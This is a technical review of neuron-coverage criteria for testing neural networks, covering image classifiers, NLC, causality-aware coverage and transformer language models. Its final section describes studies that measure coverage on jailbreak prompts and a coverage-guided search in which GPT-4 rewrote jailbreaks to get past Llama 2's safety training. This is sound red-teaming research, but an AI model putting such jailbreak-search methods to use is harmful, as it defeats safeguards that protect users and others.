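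If covering new neurons made an image more valuable for training, the first group should have produced better networks. The difference was not statistically significant on any of the 11 quality measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there is no real one, and researchers usually require less than 0.05.)

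This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of coverage in retraining, because both groups came from the same kinds of alteration and contained only misclassified images. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one, since two of the p-values were only moderately above the usual significance threshold. Several of the measures also describe the adversarial examples more directly than the network. Average distortion, for instance, measures how much an attack changed the images it succeeded on, which indicates only indirectly how hard the network was to fool.

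The replication also compared how many failures were found by DeepHunter, a coverage-driven method, and by PGD and FGSM, which follow the gradient of the network's error. Networks misclassified significantly more of the images from the gradient methods (p < 0.001). This is expected, since these methods search for errors directly, while DeepHunter alters images at random. A gradient attack therefore suits a tester who mainly wants many failures under small pixel changes. The result does not show how many failures DeepHunter would have found without coverage.

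### Why adversarial training did not repair DeepHunter's failures

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Shenao Yan and colleagues found that training against PGD made networks more robust to PGD but hardly helped on DeepHunter's images, and sometimes made the networks worse on them. Yang and colleagues likewise found that networks trained against gradient attacks were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's images than the original networks (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the failures found by gradient attacks either.

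The 2020 study explained this by the kinds of image change involved. A gradient attack alters the values of individual pixels, while DeepHunter can also rotate or blur the whole image, so the network has never seen anything like DeepHunter's images during adversarial training. To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues split DeepHunter into two versions:

- One version could adjust contrast and brightness, change some pixels and add noise. These changes are differentiable, meaning that a gradient can pass through them.
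- The other could shift, scale, shear, rotate and blur the image, which they class as non-differentiable.

Adversarial training did not help more against the first version, although it should have if the explanation were right. The two versions were also about equally good at finding failures (p = 0.45). Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of method uncover different defects even when they use the same image changes, and that repairing the coverage-driven failures will need new methods.

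Their experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, the size of the changes. "Differentiable" describes how someone could calculate a change, not how large it is. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, whereas adjusting brightness or contrast may change most pixels by more. A network trained only on small changes could easily fail on large ones of either type. Testing this would require images from both methods within the same pixel limit.

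It is also unclear whether coverage contributed to these failures. For this part of the experiment, the researchers retrained on all the images DeepHunter generated, not just those that raised coverage. A program that rotated and brightened images without measuring coverage might have found failures just as hard to repair.

Every version of retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and the drop was significant for both kinds of method (p = 0.002). Pei and colleagues had reported the opposite, but they added only 100 images to 60,000, while Yang and colleagues altered images throughout the training set, which may explain the difference. Developers cannot assume that training on generated failures improves a network's performance on ordinary images.

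### Coverage as part of the training objective

A research group at GREYC, a laboratory in Caen, France, approached robustness from the other side. In July 2023, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested whether a network becomes more robust if its training data covers its neurons more thoroughly. They did not search for new images to achieve this. They changed the training objective so that the network itself learned to spread its activations:

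objective = (error on the training data) − ν · (average coverage of the neurons)

Training minimises this objective, in which ν sets the weight of coverage. The reported tables use ν = 100. A neuron's coverage is highest when its activations are spread evenly over its range and falls as they bunch together. Unlike a count of filled sections, this measure changes smoothly, so training can follow its gradient. Piat and colleagues fixed each neuron's range right after randomly initialising the weights, which is a weakness because that range may no longer suit the network after training.

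They ran several attacks on classifiers of house numbers, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly, first under PGD and then under a "coverage attack", which alters the images only to increase coverage.

| Training method | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% / 92% | 7% / 91% | 13% / 81% |
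| Coverage in the objective | 47% / 76% | 18% / 77% | 28% / 58% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 88% / 93% | 91% / 83% | 71% / 82% |
| Adversarial training with PGD plus coverage | 65% / 94% | 54% / 92% | 34% / 84% |

Rewarding coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD on all three datasets, with almost no loss on unaltered images. Piat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that coverage, robustness and the effectiveness of attacks are not clearly correlated, and that coverage is not a relevant measure of robustness. Their main reason is that adversarial training did far better, and adding the coverage reward to it only made it less effective against PGD.

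In the table, coverage improved robustness to PGD compared with ordinary training, perhaps because it acts as a regularizer, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. But the same networks became 14 to 23 percentage points less accurate under the coverage attack. The paper's claim that coverage slightly improves every measure of robustness over ordinary training is therefore wrong for this version of the method.

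Adding a coverage term did not help the attack either. PGD alone reduced the ordinary house-number classifier's accuracy to 24%, but PGD with a coverage term reduced it only to 90%. At this weight, the search apparently used most of its allowed pixel changes to spread the activations. The weakness of this attack also explains the last row of the table, since training on its images does little to make a network resistant to a strong attack.

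## Coverage of activation distributions and causal links

Most criteria that did badly in the correlation studies treat each neuron separately and count how many of its states the tests have reached. In 2023, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology proposed two replacements. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how much they vary together. Causality-aware coverage measures how many influences between neurons can be detected from a test set.

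### The objection to separate neurons

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang argue that neurons, unlike program statements, don't work alone. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the output, and the activations of neurons in the same layer often rise and fall together. The paper illustrates this with a digit classifier that has two neurons in one of its last layers. A plot of one neuron's activation against the other's shows a separate cloud of points for each digit. Rotating the cloud for the digit 7 by 90 degrees would change how the two activations are related, but would hardly change coverage under criteria that measure each neuron separately.

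Yuan and colleagues therefore measure whole layers. They want a criterion that uses exact activation values instead of on/off states and reflects how a layer's activations are correlated, distributed and concentrated. It should also be able to use training data, be fast to calculate and update, and require no settings from the tester.

### Scoring the spread of a layer

NLC is based on covariance, which measures how two neurons vary together over a test set:

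cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to be high on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, the score is the average size of all m² covariances, ignoring their signs:

NLC(layer) = (sum of |cov(a, b)| over all neurons a and b in the layer) / m²

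The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

One example uses h1 and h2 from the small network and two test sets, one spread along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the other clustered around (0.5, 0.5).

| Spread-out input | h1 | h2 | Clustered input | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.02 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.2 | (0.49, 0.51) | 0 | 0.02 |
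| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 | (0.47, 0.53) | 0 | 0.06 |

In the spread-out set, each neuron has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.06. Their covariance is −0.04 because they are never active at the same time. The score is (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.05. In the clustered set, every activation is a tenth as large, so the score is a hundredth as large, or 0.0005. At threshold 0, both sets would cover 100% of these two neurons.

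A single number can't preserve everything in the table of covariances. Kim and colleagues show that two different patterns can have the same score. In one, a first neuron varies with a second and the second with a third, while in the other, the first varies only with the third. The score also stays the same when the cloud is rotated by 90 degrees, if that cloud is the whole test set. The rotation swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance, and neither change affects the score. If the test set also includes clouds for other digits, the score can change, because the clouds' contributions to the covariance are added together before the formula drops the sign.

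Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. It distinguishes their two patterns but takes longer to calculate. It is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, so it would not help much with wide layers and small test sets.

The sum is also sensitive to scale, so a layer with larger activations than the others dominates it. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer always contributed over 89% of the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although this may not show which of two test sets is better overall.

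### Why more tests can lower the score

Adding a test can never lower neuron coverage, but it can lower NLC. Suppose N old tests give a neuron the variance V_old, M new tests give it the variance V_new, and the two means differ by d. The combined variance is:

V = (N · V_old + M · V_new) / (N + M) + N · M · d² / (N + M)²

The first part is a weighted average, so new tests with a smaller spread lower the score unless their mean is far from the old mean. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests produce activations of 10 and −10 in a neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the set still contains both original tests.

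Yuan and colleagues knew that a new input could lower the score, so they made the calculation incremental. If an input would lower the score, the tool ignores it and restores the previous value. The score then never falls during a run, but it depends on the order of the inputs, so the same four tests can produce different scores. If 10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100 because the tool ignores 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, then to 62.5 after 10 and −10.

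To measure the effect of test order, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test data 20 times for each of three image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest, and on ImageNet between 7.5% and 10.4%. A developer who reorders a test set could therefore mistake the change in score for a real change in coverage. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to two of the original requirements, that a criterion use exact activation values and need no settings. Criteria that divide activations into fixed sections need a setting, but test order doesn't affect their scores because a section stays covered once a test reaches it.

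### Test sets with a known order

Nobody knows the true coverage of a neural network, so a criterion's score cannot be checked directly. Yuan and colleagues instead built test sets whose order of diversity they considered obvious, and checked whether each criterion ranked them in that order. For CIFAR-10, they used three sets:

- the 10,000 real test images
- 100,000 copies of 100 test images, with faint random noise added
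- 10,000 such copies

The table shows how much coverage increased on ResNet-50 beyond what the training data had already covered. The expected order is from top to bottom. Surprise is given as a number of buckets.

| Criterion | Real images | 100,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
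| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| Distance-based surprise | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

NLC gave the expected order for all three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also did so for a network that classifies film reviews, where the copies had their words shuffled. The older criteria almost always gave the highest score to the largest set. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these criteria depend on the number of inputs or their distance from the training data, rather than on diversity.

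NLC's success probably comes from its incremental rule, not the formula alone. A covariance calculated in one go would be similar for the real images and the copies, because 100 randomly chosen images have, on average, about 99% of the variance of the collection they come from, and copying them doesn't change that. The incremental rule could produce the large gaps because it keeps inputs that widen the spread and ignores the ordinary ones that would narrow it, and 10,000 different photographs will include more extreme ones than 100 will. If this explanation is right, NLC can rank these sets because of the same rule that makes it depend on input order.

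Yuan and colleagues repeated the exercise with BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. They started from 32,000 inputs spread over all classes, then kept only half or a tenth of the inputs in each class, or half or a tenth of the classes.

| Inputs to the CIFAR-10 generator | Number of inputs | NLC | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,000 | 1,051.6 | 86.7% |
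| Half of each class | 16,000 | 776.3 | 84.9% |
| A tenth of each class | 3,200 | 653.6 | 79.7% |
| Half of the classes | 16,000 | 280.7 | 82.9% |
| A tenth of the classes | 3,200 | 178.9 | 76.9% |

NLC again matched the expected order, while neuron coverage ranked the set with half of the classes above the set with a tenth of each class. That is a mistake if diversity depends more on including every class than on having five times as many images. The expected order assumes this, which is reasonable for a generator but not self-evident. On the ImageNet generator, the first three scores differed by only 5 to 8%, about as much as shuffling changed the scores of the ImageNet classifiers.

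Kim and colleagues reject the idea that test sets have a fixed order of diversity. They compared test sets by how often neurons took each activation value, averaged over the set. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images were very close to the full test set, while noisy copies of 100 similar images were far from it. But two sets can match on this average even if the images in one are repetitive, and most testers would still call 10,000 different photographs more diverse than 100 photographs with noise. The objection does show that the order depends on a definition of diversity, which the original experiment lacked.

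### Diversity and faults

A criterion can rank diversity correctly without predicting faults. Suppose we move the clustered test set so that it surrounds (0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The activations of h1 and h2 stay the same, and h3 is now 0.3 on every input, so it has no variance and adds nothing to the sum of covariances. The spread-out set still scores a hundred times higher but reveals no faults, while two of the four outputs in the clustered set are wrong.

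If the calculation started from training data in which h3 was mostly off, the jump to 0.3 could raise the score. Yuan and colleagues started from training data in their experiments, including those on faults. They expected adversarial examples to raise the score more than ordinary test images. They made the adversarial examples from training images, to avoid adding new content, using the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks. They also altered 1,000 test images with the same two methods without changing the network's answer. These altered images should raise the score, but by less than the 10,000 ordinary images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

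| Criterion | Ordinary images | Adversarial (Carlini-Wagner / PGD) | Harmless (Carlini-Wagner / PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.15% | 0.90% / 1.43% | – |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 3.94% / 13.83% | 3.33% / 0% |
| Distance-based surprise | 146 | 336 / 785 | 0 / 463 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 / 22.9 | 0.13 / 0.20 |

Only NLC met all the expectations, and it did so on the other two classifiers as well. Boundary coverage rose almost as much for harmless Carlini-Wagner alterations as for adversarial ones, which suggests that the alteration rather than the wrong output caused the increase.

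NLC might be doing the same. The harmless set had only 1,000 images, so its low score could reflect its size. The adversarial sets may have been much larger, since the attacks succeeded on over 98% of the training images. Separating faults from alterations would require comparing equal numbers of images that do and don't cause a wrong output, all with equally large changes, but that comparison is missing.

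Kim and colleagues also question whether inputs that cause errors should be expected to have high coverage, since in ordinary software one failing test usually covers less than a thorough set of passing tests. Harmless alterations can be useful too, because they bring an image closer to the point where the classifier's answer changes. To check this, they used a tool that imitates developers' mistakes to make 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and a version of it with harmless alterations detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

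### NLC as a guide for fuzzing

Kim and colleagues consider the fuzzing experiment the sounder part of the evaluation and agree that NLC can be a useful objective for a generator. Yuan and colleagues used the same fuzzer with different rules for which images to keep. In each round, it picked an image, tried up to 50 random alterations, such as rotation, blur or a change of artistic style, and kept the first one that stayed within the pixel limits and raised coverage. Each run started from 1,000 images and lasted 10,000 rounds or six hours. The results for ResNet-50 are below, where "classes" is the number of ImageNet classes among the faults.

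| Keep rule | CIFAR-10, faults / kept | ImageNet, faults / kept | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 595 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 672 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 | 4 |
| Top-50 patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 711 |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 37 / 52 | 7,902 / 10,000 | 708 |
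| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 732 |

NLC produced the most faults on both datasets, and its images were closest to real ones by Fréchet Inception Distance. NLC was quick to calculate, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and over seven minutes for distance-based surprise.

Unlike most of the fuzzing studies, this one has a baseline without coverage, but the baseline also did not apply the pixel limits, which may explain why its images looked less natural. It also accepted the first alteration every time, while a guided run could try up to 50, so NLC may have selected from far more altered images.

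NLC's lead also disappeared in the later NSGen experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 and ImageNet with the same number of seeds and the same limits. In those experiments, k-multisection coverage revealed slightly more faults than NLC, although it had kept no images in the earlier study. Neuron coverage also revealed more faults than NLC when every rule kept 1,000 images. These large reversals suggest that results depend heavily on how each study programmed the criteria and the fuzzer.

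### What the search aims for

A generator guided by NLC looks for inputs that widen the spread of activations, instead of working through a list of uncovered neurons or sections. Because the score has no fixed maximum, it does not saturate and can guide the search long after every neuron has been active.

The drawback is that an inactive neuron is no longer a target in itself. Suppose a fuzzer starts from the spread-out test set, where h3 is never on. The NLC score over all three neurons is 0.0222.

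| Candidate | Activations (h1, h2, h3) | Score with the candidate | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.0208 | discard | wrong |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.0356 | keep | correct |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.0293 | keep | wrong |

The first candidate activates h3 for the first time and reveals the fault, but it also brings h1 and h2 closer together, which lowers its NLC score. A generator guided by neuron coverage would have kept this candidate. One guided by NLC keeps the third candidate instead, which reveals the same fault with a more extreme activation. Guiding generation with NLC therefore tends to favor extreme activations and may miss moderate inputs that use the network in a new way.

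The score also gives no clear point to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that once the score stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But a neuron tested at 10 and −10 has a high variance even if no test has produced a value in between, and adding a test that does would not raise the score. A developer also can't tell from the total which part of the network needs more tests.

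### Recovering links between neurons

Covariance shows that two neurons vary together, but not whether one influences the other. Ji, Ma and colleagues, in *CC*, object that older criteria do not represent how a neuron affects those after it. Their causality-aware coverage asks how many of these influences can be detected from the activations that a test set produces. Ren and colleagues, who tried both new criteria on transformers with mixed results, describe the calculation as follows:

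1. List the links from each neuron to the neurons it feeds in the next layer.
2. Run the test set and record the activations.
3. For a link from neuron x to neuron y, reduce the influence of the other neurons that feed y, and recalculate y. The more a neuron varies with x, the more its influence shrinks.
4. Test statistically whether x and the recalculated y are independent. If they are not, the link counts as recovered.

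The score is the number of recovered links divided by the number of all links. For the third step, let v_i be one of the other neurons. Its activation is multiplied by 1 − α_i, where:

α_i = |cov(v_i, x)| / (sum of |cov(v_j, x)| over all the other neurons v_j)

The small network shows why this step helps. Consider the link from h3 to the output, using the four tests from the section on coverage criteria: (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.4), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8). Only the last one activates h3, and h1 is low there, which partly hides the effect of h3. The correlation between h3 and the output is just 0.12. Here α is 0.57 for h1 and 0.43 for h2, so the recalculated output is 0.43·h1 − 0.57·h2 + h3. Its correlation with h3 is 0.34. (Four tests are far too few for a real independence test, but they show the direction of the adjustment.)

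With only the first two tests, h3 is always zero. A constant cannot be correlated with anything, so no adjustment could recover h3's link to the output. Unlike NLC, this criterion therefore has specific uncovered targets. In this case, the unrecovered link points to the faulty weight.

Some links may be impossible to recover. If a developer repairs the network by setting the weight of h3 to zero, h3 no longer influences the output, so the score for the three links to the output cannot exceed 2/3. Test set size affects this score too, because larger sets make weak influences easier to detect. But adding tests may hide a link that was detectable before, unless the tool records which links it has recovered. To limit computation, Ren and colleagues applied the criterion to only three layers of each network, which earlier work had found sufficient.

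Ji and colleagues tested the criterion with varied real images, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger that someone has trained the network to respond to. They report that it outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with moderate overhead. Backdoors are a promising use because the trigger may reveal influences between neurons that ordinary inputs don't. Success at distinguishing such inputs is evidence about how well the criterion scores test sets, but it doesn't show that a generator targeting unrecovered links would find more faults than one making the same changes at random.

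To recover a particular link, a generator could look for inputs that vary one neuron while keeping its neighbours steady, much as the sign-sign criterion requires. However, one new input hardly changes the result of a statistical test based on thousands, so feedback would be slow and a fuzzer would probably have to judge new inputs in batches.

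## Coverage-guided testing of transformer language models

An image classifier usually receives images of one fixed size, so it is fairly easy to give each neuron a single activation per input. A language model processes texts of varying length, and each of its neurons has a separate activation for every token. A tester therefore has to decide how to combine these activations before measuring coverage, and also which parts of the model count as neurons.

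### Neurons and tokens

Language models split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A transformer passes these lists through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first is the attention module, which lets tokens exchange information. It has several heads, and each head calculates a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v) for every token. A head's output for one token is an average of the values, weighted by how well that token's query matches each key:

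head output = softmax(q · k / √d) · v

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The second part of the block, the feed-forward network, has two layers and processes each token separately.

Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers in each block as neurons:

- the outputs of all the heads, joined into one list
- the output of a further layer that mixes this list
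- the values in the middle of the feed-forward network, after its activation function
- the final values of the feed-forward network

The definition of a neuron excludes the queries, keys and values as intermediate steps. In BERT, a transformer from 2018, it gives 5,376 neurons in each of 12 blocks, or 64,512 in total.

Only the third set comes directly from an activation function. The others are weighted sums that can be negative, so these neurons have no natural point at which they switch on, and the activation threshold is even more arbitrary than in a ReLU network. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) had to set the threshold at 0.1 for their smallest model and 50 for their largest.

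To get one activation per text, Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all the tokens. They say this reduces noise and computation, and compare it to the testing of image networks, where testers often average a filter's activations over all positions in the image. Some other studies use only the last token of the prompt, and others count a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold on any token. The table shows the three rules applied to one neuron and three short texts.

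| Activation on each token | Average | Last token | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging gives the first two texts the same value, although the neuron responds strongly to one word in the first and weakly to every word in the second. With averaging and a threshold of 0.4, the third text does not cover the neuron, although it differs from the first only in having four more tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, the same response to a single word would average 0.016. This matters for test generation because altering a text often means changing only a word or two. Attention spreads the effect of the change to other tokens, but a strong response to the altered word may disappear in the average.

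### Comparing errors with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues studied six models. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoders, which process a whole text at once. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which produce text one token at a time, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The researchers trained them further for four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also included two generation tasks, translation and summarisation.

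They chose seven criteria that they could calculate on models of this size: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC with and without its incremental rule, and causality-aware coverage. The first two had three settings each, for a total of 11 settings.

To separate the effect of errors from that of new text, they built three sets of 5,000 texts for the classification tasks:

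- original texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class
- "noise" texts, made by altering letters or words without changing the model's answer
- "error" texts, made by attack programs that alter letters or words until the answer changes

In their example from the question task, misspelling "How" left the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" changed it.

Adding noise texts to the originals raised coverage almost as much as adding error texts did. Strong activation coverage of Llama 2, for instance, rose from 45.1% to as much as 68.0% with error texts. The table gives the increase in percentage points, first for noise and then for errors.

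| Criterion | Decoders | Encoders | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

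The paper's main result is that errors added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noise, averaged over all settings. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.28, which matches the totals in its text (2.849 for errors and 2.757 for noise, over 33 combinations of setting and model type). The values in the printed table add up to 1.596 and 1.520, an average difference of 0.23 percentage points. The conclusion is the same with any of these figures. Based on the printed table, noise alone produced about 95% of the increase that errors did.

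However, the average combines very different results. At a threshold of 0.75, errors raised the decoders' neuron coverage more than twice as much as noise did. The average also includes the NLC scores, which measure spread rather than the share of targets covered. Without its incremental rule, NLC fell when either set was added.

Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples and tested whether the increase from errors was larger. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations but not in ten others, including all six that used NLC. In the remaining seven there was nothing to test, mostly because the original texts had already reached nearly every target. The p-value of 0.064 for boundary coverage of the encoder-decoder model is hard to explain, because it is reported for a larger increase from errors while the paper's table shows a smaller increase.

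Error texts therefore seem to reach slightly more targets than noise, but this may not be because they are errors. An attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, so it may have changed more words than the noise program did, and the paper doesn't report that the two sets matched in the number of words changed. Conversely, averaging over tokens could hide a real difference that appears on only a few of them. The result is strong evidence that a rise in this kind of coverage is a poor sign of errors, but weaker evidence about criteria applied to individual tokens.

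### Diversity and class balance

The same criteria worked much better for identifying repetitive test sets. Following Yuan and colleagues' experiment with noisy images, Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one as large as the original set and one larger. The original texts should have the highest coverage, followed by the larger repetitive set.

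This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification, the figure given in the abstract, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. The total is 44 of 55, but the paper gives "44 out of 56", apparently a miscount. The order always held for boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage. For example, the boundary coverage of Llama 2 was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger repetitive set and 26.3% for the smaller one. For neuron coverage, the order failed mainly at low thresholds, where all three sets covered nearly all neurons.

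These results are almost the reverse of those that Yuan and colleagues obtained on images, where NLC ranked every set correctly and the older criteria favoured the largest set of noisy copies. On text, NLC and its incremental version were the least reliable, with four correct orders out of ten. A criterion that measures diversity well on images may therefore not do so on text. The reason may be that small changes to a text move the averaged activations less than noise moves those of an image, but neither study tested this.

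To test the effect of class balance, the researchers compared coverage from 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Adding a second class usually raised coverage much more than adding more texts of the first. Strong activation coverage of Llama 2 rose from 29.1% to 32.7% when the single-class set doubled, but reached 45.1% with two classes.

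The size of this effect is uncertain, because the coverage figures for the two-class sets are nearly identical to those for the original 5,000 texts. The researchers probably reused that set, which contained three or four classes rather than two in two of the four tasks. Even so, a tester choosing which unlabeled texts to send for labeling could reasonably use coverage to avoid a lopsided selection, as Ren and colleagues suggest.

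### Altering texts under coverage guidance

Replacing a single word can change what a sentence means, whereas pixels can be changed by tiny amounts. Ren and colleagues rejected swapping the positions of words because "I saw a man with a telescope" and "I saw a telescope with a man" describe different scenes. Their fuzzer instead replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words.

The fuzzer started with 1,000 randomly chosen test texts and stopped after generating 10,000 altered ones. Like other fuzzers, it added altered texts that raised coverage to its pool, but it excluded adversarial examples, which should have reduced near-duplicates. It was tested with each of the three coverage criteria that took the least computation, and with a combination that counted a rise in any of them as a rise in coverage. The baseline applied the same alterations at random.

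| Guidance | Adversarial examples among 10,000 texts | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined version produced 456 more adversarial examples than the baseline, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% relative to the baseline. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but this doesn't match any row of the table and may come from an earlier version. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more examples than the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

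The larger gains may have come from altering the same texts repeatedly rather than from coverage guidance. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random alterations of the initial texts and don't mention returning altered texts to the pool. If none were returned, only the guided versions could alter the same text more than once, and a more heavily altered text is more likely to change the answer. This would also explain the order of the results. Neuron coverage is quickly exhausted, so the version guided by it would keep few texts for further alteration, while the combined version would keep the most.

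The algorithm as printed makes this even more likely because it measures coverage once for all the altered versions of a seed. If any version raises coverage, every version that didn't change the answer joins the pool. The paper doesn't describe a control that returns texts to the pool at random.

The number of adversarial examples found also depends on the test oracle, which treats the original answer as correct for every altered text. But synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning, and changing the tense can affect whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reports no human check of the generated texts, and it counts adversarial examples rather than distinct kinds of error.

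For translation and summarisation, the researchers measured how far the altered texts lowered BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. The score fell by 7.1% with random alterations and by 10.7% with alterations guided by all three criteria. A drop in BLEU is weaker evidence of faults, because even an accurate translation of an altered sentence should differ from the reference for the original. Using all three criteria took over two hours on these tasks, compared with about 36 minutes for neuron coverage alone.

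All these results come from models that are old by 2026 standards. The largest model with detailed results, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and has about 7 billion parameters, or trained weights. Ren and colleagues found similar results for BERT, T5 and Llama 2, and concluded that model size makes little difference between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. Current systems are far larger and can work through long tasks with tools, and a comparison of three models that also differ in design is weak evidence that the results apply to them. Most of the experiments used tasks with one correct label, whereas an open-ended request can have many acceptable answers. Measuring coverage requires access to a model's activations, so outside testers cannot do it on a system whose developer keeps the weights private.

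### Coverage in tests for unsafe responses

Others had worked on closely related questions before Ren and colleagues, who call their study the first to examine traditional neuron coverage on transformer language models. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) proposed a criterion for how thoroughly tests exercise the attention layers. They used it to filter language tests that the tool CheckList generates from templates, removing more than 60% on average while keeping those that failed. This fits the later finding that coverage is good at recognising repetition.

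Zhou and colleagues examined five traditional coverage criteria on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They focused on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adding 500 paraphrases to a set of 1,500 ordinary questions raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.2% relative to its starting value. Adding 500 plain harmful requests instead raised it by 6.2%, and adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%. Replacing 500 of the original questions with jailbreaks, which kept the set the same size, also raised coverage on all four models.

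This looks more promising than the results of Ren and colleagues, perhaps partly because Zhou and colleagues read activations only at the last token of the prompt. In a decoder, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. When Zhou and colleagues instead measured coverage while the model generated its answer, the difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models.

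However, the experiment had no equivalent of the noise texts, such as a set of harmless questions in the long, unusual templates that jailbreaks often use. Two of the models had no safety training, and one of them, Pythia-12B, showed the largest increase, at 24.1%. Coverage therefore seems to respond at least partly to unusual wording, rather than to prompts that get past a model's safety training.

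Zhou and colleagues also ran a small generation experiment on the chat version of Llama 2. GPT-4 rewrote each of five jailbreaks ten times. The guided search then continued from the version that raised coverage most, while the baseline continued from a random one. This baseline is fairer than the one in Ren and colleagues' experiment, because both searches could build on earlier rewrites. After five rounds of 50 rewrites each, the paper reports 32 successful jailbreaks with guidance and 12 without, though it is unclear whether these are running totals or counts for the last round. The guided search already led by six to two in the first round, before it had used coverage to select any rewrites. That early lead must come from chance or from some other difference between the searches, so the final gap is weak evidence for guidance.

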